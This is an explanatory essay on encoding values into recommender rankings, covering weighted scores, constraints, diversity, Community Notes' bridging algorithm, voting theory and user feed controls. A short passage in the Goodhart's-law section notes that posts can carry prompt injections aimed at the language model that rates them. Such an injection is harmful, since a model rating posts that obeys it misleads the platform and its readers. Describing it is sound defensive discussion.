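Most large recommenders use a weighted sum, as X does. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite leaked documents that describe one at TikTok, which combined predicted likes, comments, plays and watch time. A value can enter the sum as one more term. If constructiveness has weight w and engagement has the rest, then:

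Score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × constructiveness

Here is how three posts fare:

| Post | Engagement | Constructiveness | Score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.8w | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.1w | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.6w | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

B overtakes A when 0.6 + 0.1w equals 0.9 − 0.8w, at w = 1/3. C overtakes A at w = 3/7, or about 0.43, and overtakes B at w = 0.6. The order changes only at these points, so raising w from 0.45 to 0.55 has no effect on it, while raising w from 0.42 to 0.44 swaps A and C. A team therefore has to judge a weight by the lists it produces rather than by its size.

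The weights also can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the measures. At w = 0.3, the order is A, B, C. If the newspaper switches to a classifier that makes the same judgments but reports them on a scale from 0 to 6, the constructiveness scores become 0.6, 4.2 and 5.4, and the totals become 0.81, 1.68 and 1.83. The order reverses to C, B, A, even though the newspaper could still truthfully announce that constructiveness counts for 30%.

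X's published weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, caused the same confusion. People concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular reader will react, and that reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any influence. If a reader has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 and the report subtracts only about 0.02.

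Engineers can reduce the problem by putting every measure on a common scale, for example by counting how many standard deviations each post is above the average. But the average depends on which posts they include. If the newspaper recalculates it after a quiet week, the weight of engagement relative to constructiveness will change without anyone having decided that it should.

### Choosing the weights

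Employees usually set the weights by hand, using experiments, surveys and their own judgment. Milli, Pierson and Garg offer a more principled way to combine several signs that a user values an item. For each action, they consider how much more often people perform it on items they value than on items they don't, and how noisy the system's predictions of it are. If creators don't adapt to the weights and the prediction errors are independent, the best weight for the user is proportional to that difference divided by the variance of the predictions.

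Suppose the gap between valued and unvalued items is 30 percentage points for shares and 10 for clicks. Suppose also that predictions for shares have six times the variance, because shares are rarer. The formula gives 30/6 = 5 for shares and 10/1 = 10 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight despite their smaller gap. When Milli and colleagues applied their approach to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, the resulting weights also reduced misinformation, although the formula wasn't designed to do that.

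This method can't determine how much constructiveness is worth compared with engagement, because it assumes that every signal is evidence of the same thing. Software can also search for weights that maximise some overall goal, but someone has to choose that goal first. This means answering questions like the one Stray and colleagues ask about whether a product is better or worse if people view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction.

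### Limits instead of weights

A constraint sets a minimum or maximum and lets the system choose any selection that satisfies it. Suppose the newspaper has room for two of the three posts and requires an average constructiveness of at least 0.5. A and B have the highest combined engagement, 1.5, but their average constructiveness is only 0.4. A and C just meet the requirement, with engagement of 1.2. B and C meet it easily, but with engagement of 0.9. The system therefore shows A and C, the pair with the highest engagement among those that meet the requirement. No value of w would produce this pair, because B is never last under the weighted score.

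A constraint sets a minimum level of constructiveness, but the newspaper can't know in advance how much of what readers want it will have to leave out. On a day with many good posts, the minimum may push out nothing readers wanted. On a bad day it may push out most of it, or there may be no list that meets the minimum. A weight sets how much of what readers want the newspaper will give up for a given gain in constructiveness, and the newspaper accepts whatever level results. A weight is usually good enough for an aim like constructiveness, where slightly less is only slightly worse.

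Rights need more protection than a term in a sum can give. Suppose the job site's formula subtracted 10 points for showing women half as many adverts for senior posts as it showed men, and added a point for every thousand extra clicks. The discriminatory ranking would then score higher whenever it brought in more than 10,000 extra clicks, and a larger penalty would only raise the number of clicks needed. Stray and colleagues note that a system may need to encode rights that other people's preferences can't override, which means keeping those rights out of the sum.

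The case for a limit is strongest when some people lose so that others gain, and the losers have no reason to accept the loss. A woman who never sees a job advert, for example, gets nothing from other users' clicks. Designers should also be able to keep the limit. They can avoid inferring illnesses without consent by not running a model that does so, but they can't guarantee that no post will ever upset anyone. If a team turns every value into a limit, the limits will soon conflict and the software will have to break one of them. Keeping even a good limit may do too much harm in an emergency, so a team should write down any exceptions in advance.

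X uses both approaches. It lowers a post's score when it predicts that a user is likely to report the post, but other predictions can offset this. A separate visibility check can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, and a dropped post is not shown however high its ranking score.

Telling a language model to respect a limit doesn't create one. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three models reorder YouTube's suggestions for political videos. One prompt asked only for a good match with the person's viewing history. Another also asked for more variety and told the model to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. The researchers then measured how often such a video outranked an ordinary one, in sessions where people had been watching right-leaning videos:

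| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the viewing history | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Also diversify and demote | 43% | 24% | 29% |

YouTube's own order scored 48%. The longer prompt lost much of the first prompt's gain in relevance, but its rankings were still about as relevant as YouTube's or slightly more so. That is a good result for a few sentences of instructions. However, even with the model that followed the instructions best, a conspiratorial or extreme video came out ahead in about a quarter of comparisons. The labels were also rough, since human judges agreed with the labelling model on only 62% of the videos it flagged. A platform that wants a real limit should check the finished list with ordinary code, though the check will be only as accurate as the labels.

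### Scoring whole lists

A score for single posts can't capture diversity. The first article against the bypass tells readers of the newspaper something new, while the sixth tells them very little. In principle, the system should compare complete lists, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten articles from a thousand. Engineers therefore build the list one item at a time, with what is known as a greedy algorithm:

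1. Put the item with the highest score first.
2. Reduce the score of each remaining item according to how similar it is to those already chosen.
3. Add the item that now has the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

Suppose three articles support the bypass, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two oppose it, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Ranking by score alone would put the three supporting articles first. Suppose the system instead subtracts 0.15 from an article's score for each article already chosen from the same side. The first supporting article keeps its score of 0.9 and takes first place. The next falls to 0.65, which still beats 0.6, so it takes second. The last falls to 0.4, so the opposing article with 0.6 takes third. With a penalty of 0.25, that opposing article would have come second.

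The algorithm is fast but can miss the best list, because it never removes an item it has already picked. For example, suppose an overview article has a score of 0.9 and two opposing essays have scores of 0.8 each. Pairing the overview with either essay incurs a similarity penalty of 0.5, while the essays don't resemble each other. The algorithm picks the overview and then an essay, for a total of 0.9 + (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.2. The two essays together would have scored 1.6.

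According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies a more elaborate method to roughly its top 150 posts. A single setting, currently 0.65, balances score against variety, and at 1 the score would dominate. X then sorts the chosen posts by their original scores, so variety affects which posts X chooses but not their order. Someone who reads only the first three posts could still see three similar ones.

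A single list may also be too little to judge diversity by. A reader who sees only supporters of the bypass on Monday and only opponents on Tuesday has still seen both sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of a long series of choices, could be used to plan for diversity over days or weeks. So far it has mostly been used to increase long-term engagement.

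### An early test with democratic values

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind of ranking in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They wanted to build an objective function, the quantity that a system tries to maximise, from an established social science measure. They took eight anti-democratic attitudes from political science, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how strongly each post would promote each attitude. Adding the ratings gave every post a total between 8 and 24.

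In March 2023, 1,380 American supporters of the two main parties took part in an experiment. Most of them read 60 posts on a mock social media site, which took about seven minutes on average. Jia and colleagues used the ratings in three ways, which correspond to three of the places where a value can act. One feed put the most anti-democratic posts last. Another replaced them with pro-democratic posts. The third kept the order by engagement but blurred them behind a warning. Other participants saw a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, a politically balanced feed or no feed at all. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the answers to measure animosity:

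| Feed | Animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts last | −5.0 |
| Chronological | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind warnings | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Politically balanced | −1.0 (could be chance) |

Moving the posts down lowered animosity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and participants spent no less time on the feed. The warnings did worse, especially among Republicans. People who saw them were also much more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech, although the other two feeds interfered with the posts at least as much. An interface change is more transparent about what the platform is doing, which may be why people objected to it.

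Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate the posts, and its total scores correlated well with the researchers' (0.75). In June 2023 they repeated the experiment with 558 new participants. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the feed based on human ratings and 69.3 with the one based on GPT-4's. A language model could therefore replace the human raters and reduce animosity by almost as much.

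The results are weaker evidence for ranking by democratic values than they first appear. The chronological feed did just as well, so the benefit may have come from dropping engagement ranking. The feed that moved posts down ignored engagement altogether (w = 1), so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a feed combined engagement with democratic values. The effect was clear only among people with weak party loyalties, and no feed reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting the result of a lost election. Every post in the experiment was also political, whereas Jia and colleagues cite estimates of 2% for Facebook and 6% for Twitter, so the ranking would have far fewer posts to move in a real feed.

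Later systems changed several parts of this design. Researchers now often use browser extensions to reorder people's own feeds as they scroll, and have begun to measure the effects outside the laboratory. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes this technique. Alexandria offers 78 values instead of one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users give each of 19 values a weight between −1 and 1, so a feed can show less of a value as well as more. They acknowledge that a weighted sum can't express preferences about combinations of values, such as wanting posts about achievement only if they are also humble. Ghasemian and colleagues used prompts, which can express such a preference in a sentence, but nobody can look up how much weight the model gave it.

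### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the newspaper gives engagement and constructiveness equal weight, so B comes first. A manager then asks for civility as well, and the team gives all three measures a third each. If the civility classifier gives the posts the same scores as the constructiveness classifier, this change only raises the weight of constructiveness from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the team meant to add a new value. Because that weight is now above 0.6, C moves to the top.

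The scoring scheme in Jia and colleagues' experiment had a fault of this kind. Name-calling and emotional or exaggerated language raised a post's ratings both for partisan animosity and for supporting undemocratic practices, even if it didn't mention any such practices. A furious post about a real injustice could therefore be demoted twice for its tone. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger is sometimes appropriate and recommend balancing several values.

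Engagement has the same problem on a larger scale, because a popular post tends to attract likes, replies and shares together. If one value competes with dozens of engagement predictions, its stated weight is a poor measure of its influence. Engineers can check each measure's influence by removing the measures one at a time and counting how many posts change position. If removing civility changes almost nothing while constructiveness stays in, the two probably measure the same thing.

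### Creators who adapt to the score

Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Its internal research found that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation and toxic content. According to leaked documents, European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative and led them towards more extreme policies.

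The theory in *Choosing the Right Weights* probably understates how much manipulation by creators harms users. In its model, two creators compete for one user's attention and put equal effort into manipulation. Their efforts cancel out, so the user sees the same ranking as before and only the creators lose. But the model assumes that manipulation doesn't change the value of the content, whereas a party that makes its posts nastier to win reactions also makes them worse.

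X seems to be trying to stop rewarding one such tactic. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in December 2026 the code began checking its top 200 candidates for labels on posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says it doesn't count predicted replies for a post with the reply label. Mick, who reads the code with the help of an AI model, couldn't confirm that X had switched on the step that discounts replies. X would also need to distinguish fishing for replies from asking a sincere question, and the teacher's question to her neighbours about how to save the library is close to both.

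Goodhart's law applies to value classifiers too. A campaigner could open every attack with "I respect those who disagree" just to raise its constructiveness score. Jia and colleagues warn of a cruder trick, prompt injection, in which a post contains instructions for the language model that rates it.

### Good posts that never reach the ranking

A ranking can only reorder the posts in its pool. If post C never enters the pool, a newspaper that raises w to 0.9 will see B at the top, with no sign that anything is missing. The system by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues has this limitation, because it reorders only posts that X has already selected for the user, largely by predicted engagement.

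In Ghasemian and colleagues' data, the pool of 30 candidates included the video a person watched next in only 1.1% of sessions. A reranker working from those candidates could almost never have put that video at the top. The real pools may have included it more often, because the researchers had to reconstruct the candidates by replaying people's viewing histories through automated accounts. People also find videos through searches and links.

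The newspaper could test for this by scoring a random sample of posts from outside the pool. If many of them are more constructive than the posts inside it, the team should change how it collects candidates before adjusting w.

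## Choosing one ranking rule for users who disagree

A newspaper that measures constructiveness accurately and weights it sensibly can still fail many readers, because they want different things from the same feed. Some readers would give constructiveness a weight of 0.7, which puts post C first in the earlier example. Others would give it 0.2, which puts A first. If the newspaper settles on 0.45, B comes first, although neither group would have ranked it first.

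Readers also interpret the same post differently. Two readers who both give tolerance the highest possible weight may still disagree about how high to rank the immigration post from the earlier example.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a recommender trained on users' ratings can serve the majority well and a minority badly, even if everyone rates honestly. This happens when most people like popular items, the minority likes niche ones, and the system rarely recommends anything unfamiliar. To reduce computation, the system keeps only the patterns that explain the most ratings, so it can discard the minority's tastes entirely and still predict most ratings well. The proof assumes that the two groups' tastes have nothing in common, which is more extreme than most real cases.

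### Three posts and two groups

Suppose the newspaper has room for one post at the top of its app. The readers fall into two groups, which approve of three posts at these rates:

| Post | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Average over all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Four reasonable rules give four different results:

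| Rule | What readers see | Larger group's approval | Smaller group's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | P | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | Q | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Separate feeds | P for the larger group, R for the smaller | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One shared feed, split 60/40 | P 60% of the time, R 40% | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Choosing the rule with the highest average approval assumes that everyone's approval counts equally and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Replacing Q with P lowers approval more for each member of the smaller group (0.45) than it raises it for each member of the larger group (0.35), but P still has the higher average because the larger group has more people.

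The second rule puts the people who are doing worst first, however much the others lose. It would still choose Q if the smaller group were only 1% of readers. Value dams give small groups a similar power to block what others want.

Separate feeds get the most approval. Choosing them for that reason assumes that all that matters is how much people like their own feeds, and that nobody has reason to care what others see. Letting people set their own weights, as Alexandria does, relies on the same assumption. It seems right for songs. But if P and R are rival accounts of the bypass, each group will read only its own side's account before the vote. Some things, such as a correction attached to a post, also have to be the same for everyone.

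The split feed divides attention among groups in proportion to their size, like seats in a parliament. It is slightly better than Q for the larger group and clearly worse for the smaller one. A newspaper might still prefer it because it shows everyone what each group cares about most, while Q may be a post that nobody feels strongly about.

The average also depends on who supplies the ratings. P has a higher average than Q only if the larger group makes up more than 56.25% of the total. If that group is 55% of readers but supplies 60% of the ratings because its members use the app more, the newspaper will choose P even though Q has the higher average across all readers. Milano and colleagues point out that Spotify's pooled payments likewise favour people who listen for more hours.

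### Bridging-based ranking

The second rule is a simple form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes its aim as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Unlike engagement-based ranking, which shows people what similar users liked, bridging-based ranking also counts the reactions of dissimilar users.

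The usual signal is "diverse approval". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used two such measures to rank statements. One, max-min agreement, scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, so it would rank Q first. Ovadya and Thorburn also suggest asking people, soon after they see certain posts, how warmly they feel towards each political party, or using classifiers to detect contempt.

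People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A supporter of the bypass may appreciate an opponent's clear account of the flood risk and still want the road. Bridging also involves more than showing people the other side, which Ovadya and Thorburn warn can increase division. Diverse approval is only a proxy for better relations between the two sides, so researchers need experiments such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to find out whether a new ranking changes how people feel.

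### How Community Notes works

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then uses these ratings to select which notes everyone sees. It doesn't rank the feed, but the same method could score posts.

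The core of the algorithm predicts how a person u will rate a note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity. It is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the score that decides publication.
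- f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single line that runs from negative to positive.
- f<sub>n</sub> is the note's viewpoint on the same line. If f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> have the same sign, their product is positive and the model expects a higher rating.

The software finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the software repeats this every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. It publishes a note if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, f<sub>n</sub> is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

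To see how this differs from a majority vote, ignore the penalty and suppose that μ and i<sub>u</sub> add up to 0.3 for every rater. Ninety raters with a viewpoint of 1 call a note helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of −1 call it unhelpful. The note has 90% support, but the only values that fit are i<sub>n</sub> = 0.2 and f<sub>n</sub> = 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Shared viewpoint accounts for most of the support in the model, so X would not publish the note. If all 100 raters had called it helpful, i<sub>n</sub> would be 0.7 and f<sub>n</sub> would be 0.

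The penalty lowers scores most for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. For example, suppose a note's ratings average 0.6 after subtracting the baseline, generosity and viewpoint terms. With ten ratings, it scores 6/19, or 0.32, and stays hidden. With 18, it scores 10.8/27, or exactly 0.40, which is just enough for it to be shown. If a nineteenth person then rates it 0.1 better than the model expected, the score falls to 10.9/28, or 0.39, so a favourable rating can hide the note.

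The algorithm learns the line from past ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, so the line represents whatever division best explains those ratings. Meta built its own version on X's code, and in March 2026 its independent Oversight Board examined the plan to use it outside the United States. An expert quoted in the board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* pointed out that raters in some country might divide mainly over memes or a football star. The algorithm would then bridge that division instead of the one that leads to violence.

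### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes X publishes seem mostly accurate where researchers have checked them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are a fairly easy test because good medical evidence is available, and accuracy could be lower on a disputed news story. X also shows some notes to randomly chosen raters, and in Laprevotte's data about 91% of their verdicts on published notes were favourable. These verdicts measure how helpful raters found the notes, which can differ from how accurate the notes were.

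Speed and coverage are much weaker. The main estimates are:

| Source | Period | Notes published | Average delay after the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study cited by the Oversight Board | January 2021 to January 2025 | 8.3% | 26 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Up to mid-2025 (delay from January 2023) | 11.5% | 65.7 hours |
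| Laprevotte | November 2025 to August 2026 | 10.7% | Not given |

The two delays differ a lot, perhaps partly because they were measured over different periods, but both are too long. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it takes around 48 hours.

Many proposed notes are bad, so a low publication rate isn't a fault in itself. But the Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts that each had an accurate proposed note, and X never showed that note to users in 74% of cases. The system may also do worst in emergencies. During the riots after the 2024 Southport attack in Britain, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026)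 reports that displaying a note can polarise later ratings, which may push its score back below the threshold and cause X to stop showing it.

AI has increased the supply of notes. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and a year later it was publishing 86% more notes a day. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes published in June 2026. But people still rate the notes, and there aren't enough raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that an AI drafted and then revised in response to volunteers' suggestions. Revision improved the notes, but X published them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and too few people rated them.

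Changing the publication rule could help. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement of the core algorithm except the score of 0.40. About a third would have reached that score if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X published earlier, on eight measures covering both sides. In a replay of past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. When both rules published a note, the new rule typically did so 0.9 hours sooner. Random raters liked the additional notes slightly less than the ones X had published (86% against 91%).

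The new rule also changes who can manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. A platform might accept this if it is worried about censorship by hostile groups, but probably shouldn't if it is worried about false notes.

### When raters learn to agree

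Bridging only works if people report what they think. In September 2022, X began to tie the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the final verdict on a note. This was meant to reward reliable people, but it also gave those in the minority a reason to rate notes the way they expected the majority to.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes more than other raters did. This pattern fits the theory that people were protecting their status but doesn't prove it, because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time and new people kept joining.

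If the theory is right, the measured agreement between the two sides partly reflects pressure to conform. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters who judge consistently, whether or not they agree with the verdict. Someone who reliably disagrees with most people would then keep their influence. In a test on past data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%.

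### WeBuildAI: models that vote

Community Notes infers people's viewpoints, and almost none of the people it affects helped to choose its formula. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues took a different approach in *WeBuildAI* (2019), working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the driver time, but a distant one may serve poorer people.

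Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff all helped to design the rule:

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in such things as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software learned a model of the person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whichever model represented them better.
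2. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
3. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it. Participants also decided how much the votes of each stakeholder group should count, and gave the most weight to the staff.
4. A member of staff sees the recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

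Participants were generally confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made them see the process as fairer. When Lee and colleagues ran the rule on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the journeys longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one local service and a small group of participants who spent hours on the task. The decision also involved only a few relevant factors. Ranking a social media feed involves far more, and few users would spend that long making comparisons.

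A vote doesn't necessarily protect a minority either. In the example with two groups, the larger group ranks the posts P, Q, R and the smaller group ranks them R, Q, P. With two points for first place and one for second, every 100 readers give P 120 points, Q 100 and R 80. P wins because the rankings don't record that the smaller group finds Q acceptable and P almost worthless.

### What voting rules cannot do

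Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its most famous result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can always produce a consistent order and also meet these four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
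- If everyone prefers P to Q, the overall ranking puts P above Q.
- The order of P and Q depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of R.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Deciding each pair of options by majority vote can fail to produce a consistent order. If three equal groups of users rank the posts P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, two-thirds of users prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P, so there is no top post.

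The Borda count breaks the third condition. Suppose 60 readers rank the posts P, Q, R and 40 rank them Q, R, P. Q wins with 140 points to P's 120. If a filter removes R, which nobody ranked first, P beats Q by 60 to 40. A recommender's candidate stage changes the list of options all the time, so a post that no one particularly wants could determine which of two others comes first.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem. If a rule picks one winner and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The rule that helps the worse-off group is easy to exploit. If the larger group falsely reports 0 approval for Q and R, P becomes the post with the best result for the worse-off group.

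Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so recommenders can avoid its limits by using ratings. Averaging approval ratings meets all four conditions and always produces a consistent order. However, averages make sense only if a rating means the same thing from everyone. If each point of approval from the smaller group represented 20% more satisfaction than a point from the larger group, Q would overtake P. Comparing different kinds of stakeholder, such as listeners and musicians, is even harder. The generosity term in Community Notes partly helps by correcting for people who rate everything highly, but it doesn't show whether they are easily pleased or really are more satisfied.

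Recommenders can also avoid the problem by giving people different feeds or by taking turns, as the split between P and R does. Neither option is available for a note that everyone sees, so designers have to decide which condition they can best do without.

### Does bridging bury justified complaints?

Critics worry that bridging rewards whatever offends nobody. Ovadya and Thorburn share this concern, and warn that diverse approval could encourage shallow content such as cat memes. More cat memes would raise the score without improving political discussion. One remedy is to compare only posts on the same topic. For example, the newspaper could use bridging only to choose between posts about the bypass. It could also add a measure of how informative each post is.

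Some critics suspect that bridging amounts to majority rule. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) reports that a simple majority vote matched 99.1% of Community Notes' decisions on 1,670 notes, all of which the algorithm had already classified as helpful or not helpful. The sample left out notes still waiting for a decision, which are the great majority and include many that only one side likes. The two methods would differ most on those notes.

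The most serious worry is about people whom both sides dislike. Suppose two large groups each make up 45% of a country's users and a religious minority makes up the other 10%. They approve of three posts at these rates:

| Post | First large group | Second large group | Minority | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur against the minority | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
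| A cat video | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A complaint that landlords turn the minority away | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Each score is the approval rate in the group that approves least. If the algorithm accounts only for the division between the large groups, and half the minority falls on each side of it, the slur ranks first because both large groups share the prejudice. The Oversight Board considers this a real risk. It cites evidence from South Asian organisations that notes in India, where divisions of religion, caste and language overlap, have sometimes favoured the majority, but says the evidence is too limited to show how common the problem is.

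Experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents an algorithm from accounting for several divisions at once. In the example, recognising the minority as a third group moves the slur to last place. This works only if enough minority members take part for the algorithm to detect the division. The Board therefore advised Meta to test the system first and to be extremely cautious where a single division doesn't explain a country's conflicts. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta accepts the recommendations in part and promises to consider the Board's criteria as it expands the programme.

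With the third group added, the complaint still ranks below the cat video, and its score falls because most people would rather not hear it. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that even destructive conflict can drive social change. They reply that bridging should improve conflict rather than suppress it, and that designers may need to add constraints. But a formula based on approval can't distinguish a justified complaint from an unjustified one if both are unpopular.

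The risk is smaller in Community Notes than in a feed. If the two sides can't agree on a note, the complaint stays up without one, although the large groups could still agree on a misleading note. In a feed, a low bridging score means few people see the complaint. The newspaper could limit the damage by giving bridging a modest weight and reserving some places for well-evidenced complaints from small groups, however little approval they get. An editor would have to check the evidence, for example by asking the landlords how many tenants they had turned away and why.

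## Letting users set the values of their own feed

Bridging gives everyone the same ranking and tries to make it acceptable to opposing groups. A platform can instead let people decide how to rank their own feeds. The newspaper would not have to decide how highly to value constructiveness for all its readers, because those who want more could ask for it. This works only if people can express what they want in a form the software can follow, and if their choices mainly affect themselves.

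### Five kinds of control

Suppose a reader is tired of insults in posts about the bypass but still wants to follow the dispute. Platforms could offer her five kinds of control.

The simplest control is a button. According to Meta, Facebook users can choose "Show more" or "Show less" on a post, snooze an account or mark it as a favourite. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* explains that hiding a short video also leads to fewer similar ones. But users can't specify what counts as similar. If someone hides an insulting post about a bypass, the system may infer that she dislikes the topic, the author or the insults.

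A topic list is more explicit. Meta's "Your Algorithm" tool shows Facebook users the interests the system has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics. If the reader removes the bypass from her list, she also loses the civil posts about it. In October 2026, the newsletter platform Substack added dials for video and long articles and a way to mute keywords (*You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026).

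A value slider would let a user ask for more respectful posts without naming a subject. The setting would apply to every post in her feed, including those about football.

In a written instruction, she could say exactly what she wants, such as "keep the bypass, but show me fewer insults." *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook added a chatbot prompt for such requests in October and may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make requests to the algorithm in a public post, according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). That is convenient, but someone who asks for fewer posts about pregnancy may reveal more to their followers than they intended. Users also can't see how much weight the system gives their words.

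Lastly, the reader could choose a different feed. Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a ranking algorithm, has thousands of them. Choosing one takes little effort, but she has to accept all the decisions of whoever built it. Attie, an app that launched by invitation only in March, builds a new Bluesky feed from a written description, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026).

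### Topics and values

Most of these controls cover topics, formats or accounts, not values. A topic is what a post is about, while a value is something a post presents as important. A reader who removes politics from her feed loses both a furious attack on the council and a patient explanation of its budget. If she instead raises the setting for tolerance, she may get the explanation, along with tolerant posts about religion and football.

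Values are hard to separate completely from topics. One person who tried Alexandria, the extension with 78 values, found that their chosen values brought in a lot of political posts, and had to work out which value was responsible. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that a growing library of values could fill up with entries that are really topic filters.

People need both kinds of control, but platforms should make clear which one they are offering. Facebook's prompt accepts ordinary language, so a user could ask for humbler posts. But Meta presents the tool as a way to describe interests, and it is unclear how well the tool would handle that request.

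### Sliders for nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could control values directly. They chose Schwartz's 19 values because the list is short but covers a wide range of human motives. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to pull against each other. The circle has four broad regions:

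- Self-transcendence, which includes caring, tolerance and protecting nature.
- Conservation, which includes tradition, security and obeying rules.
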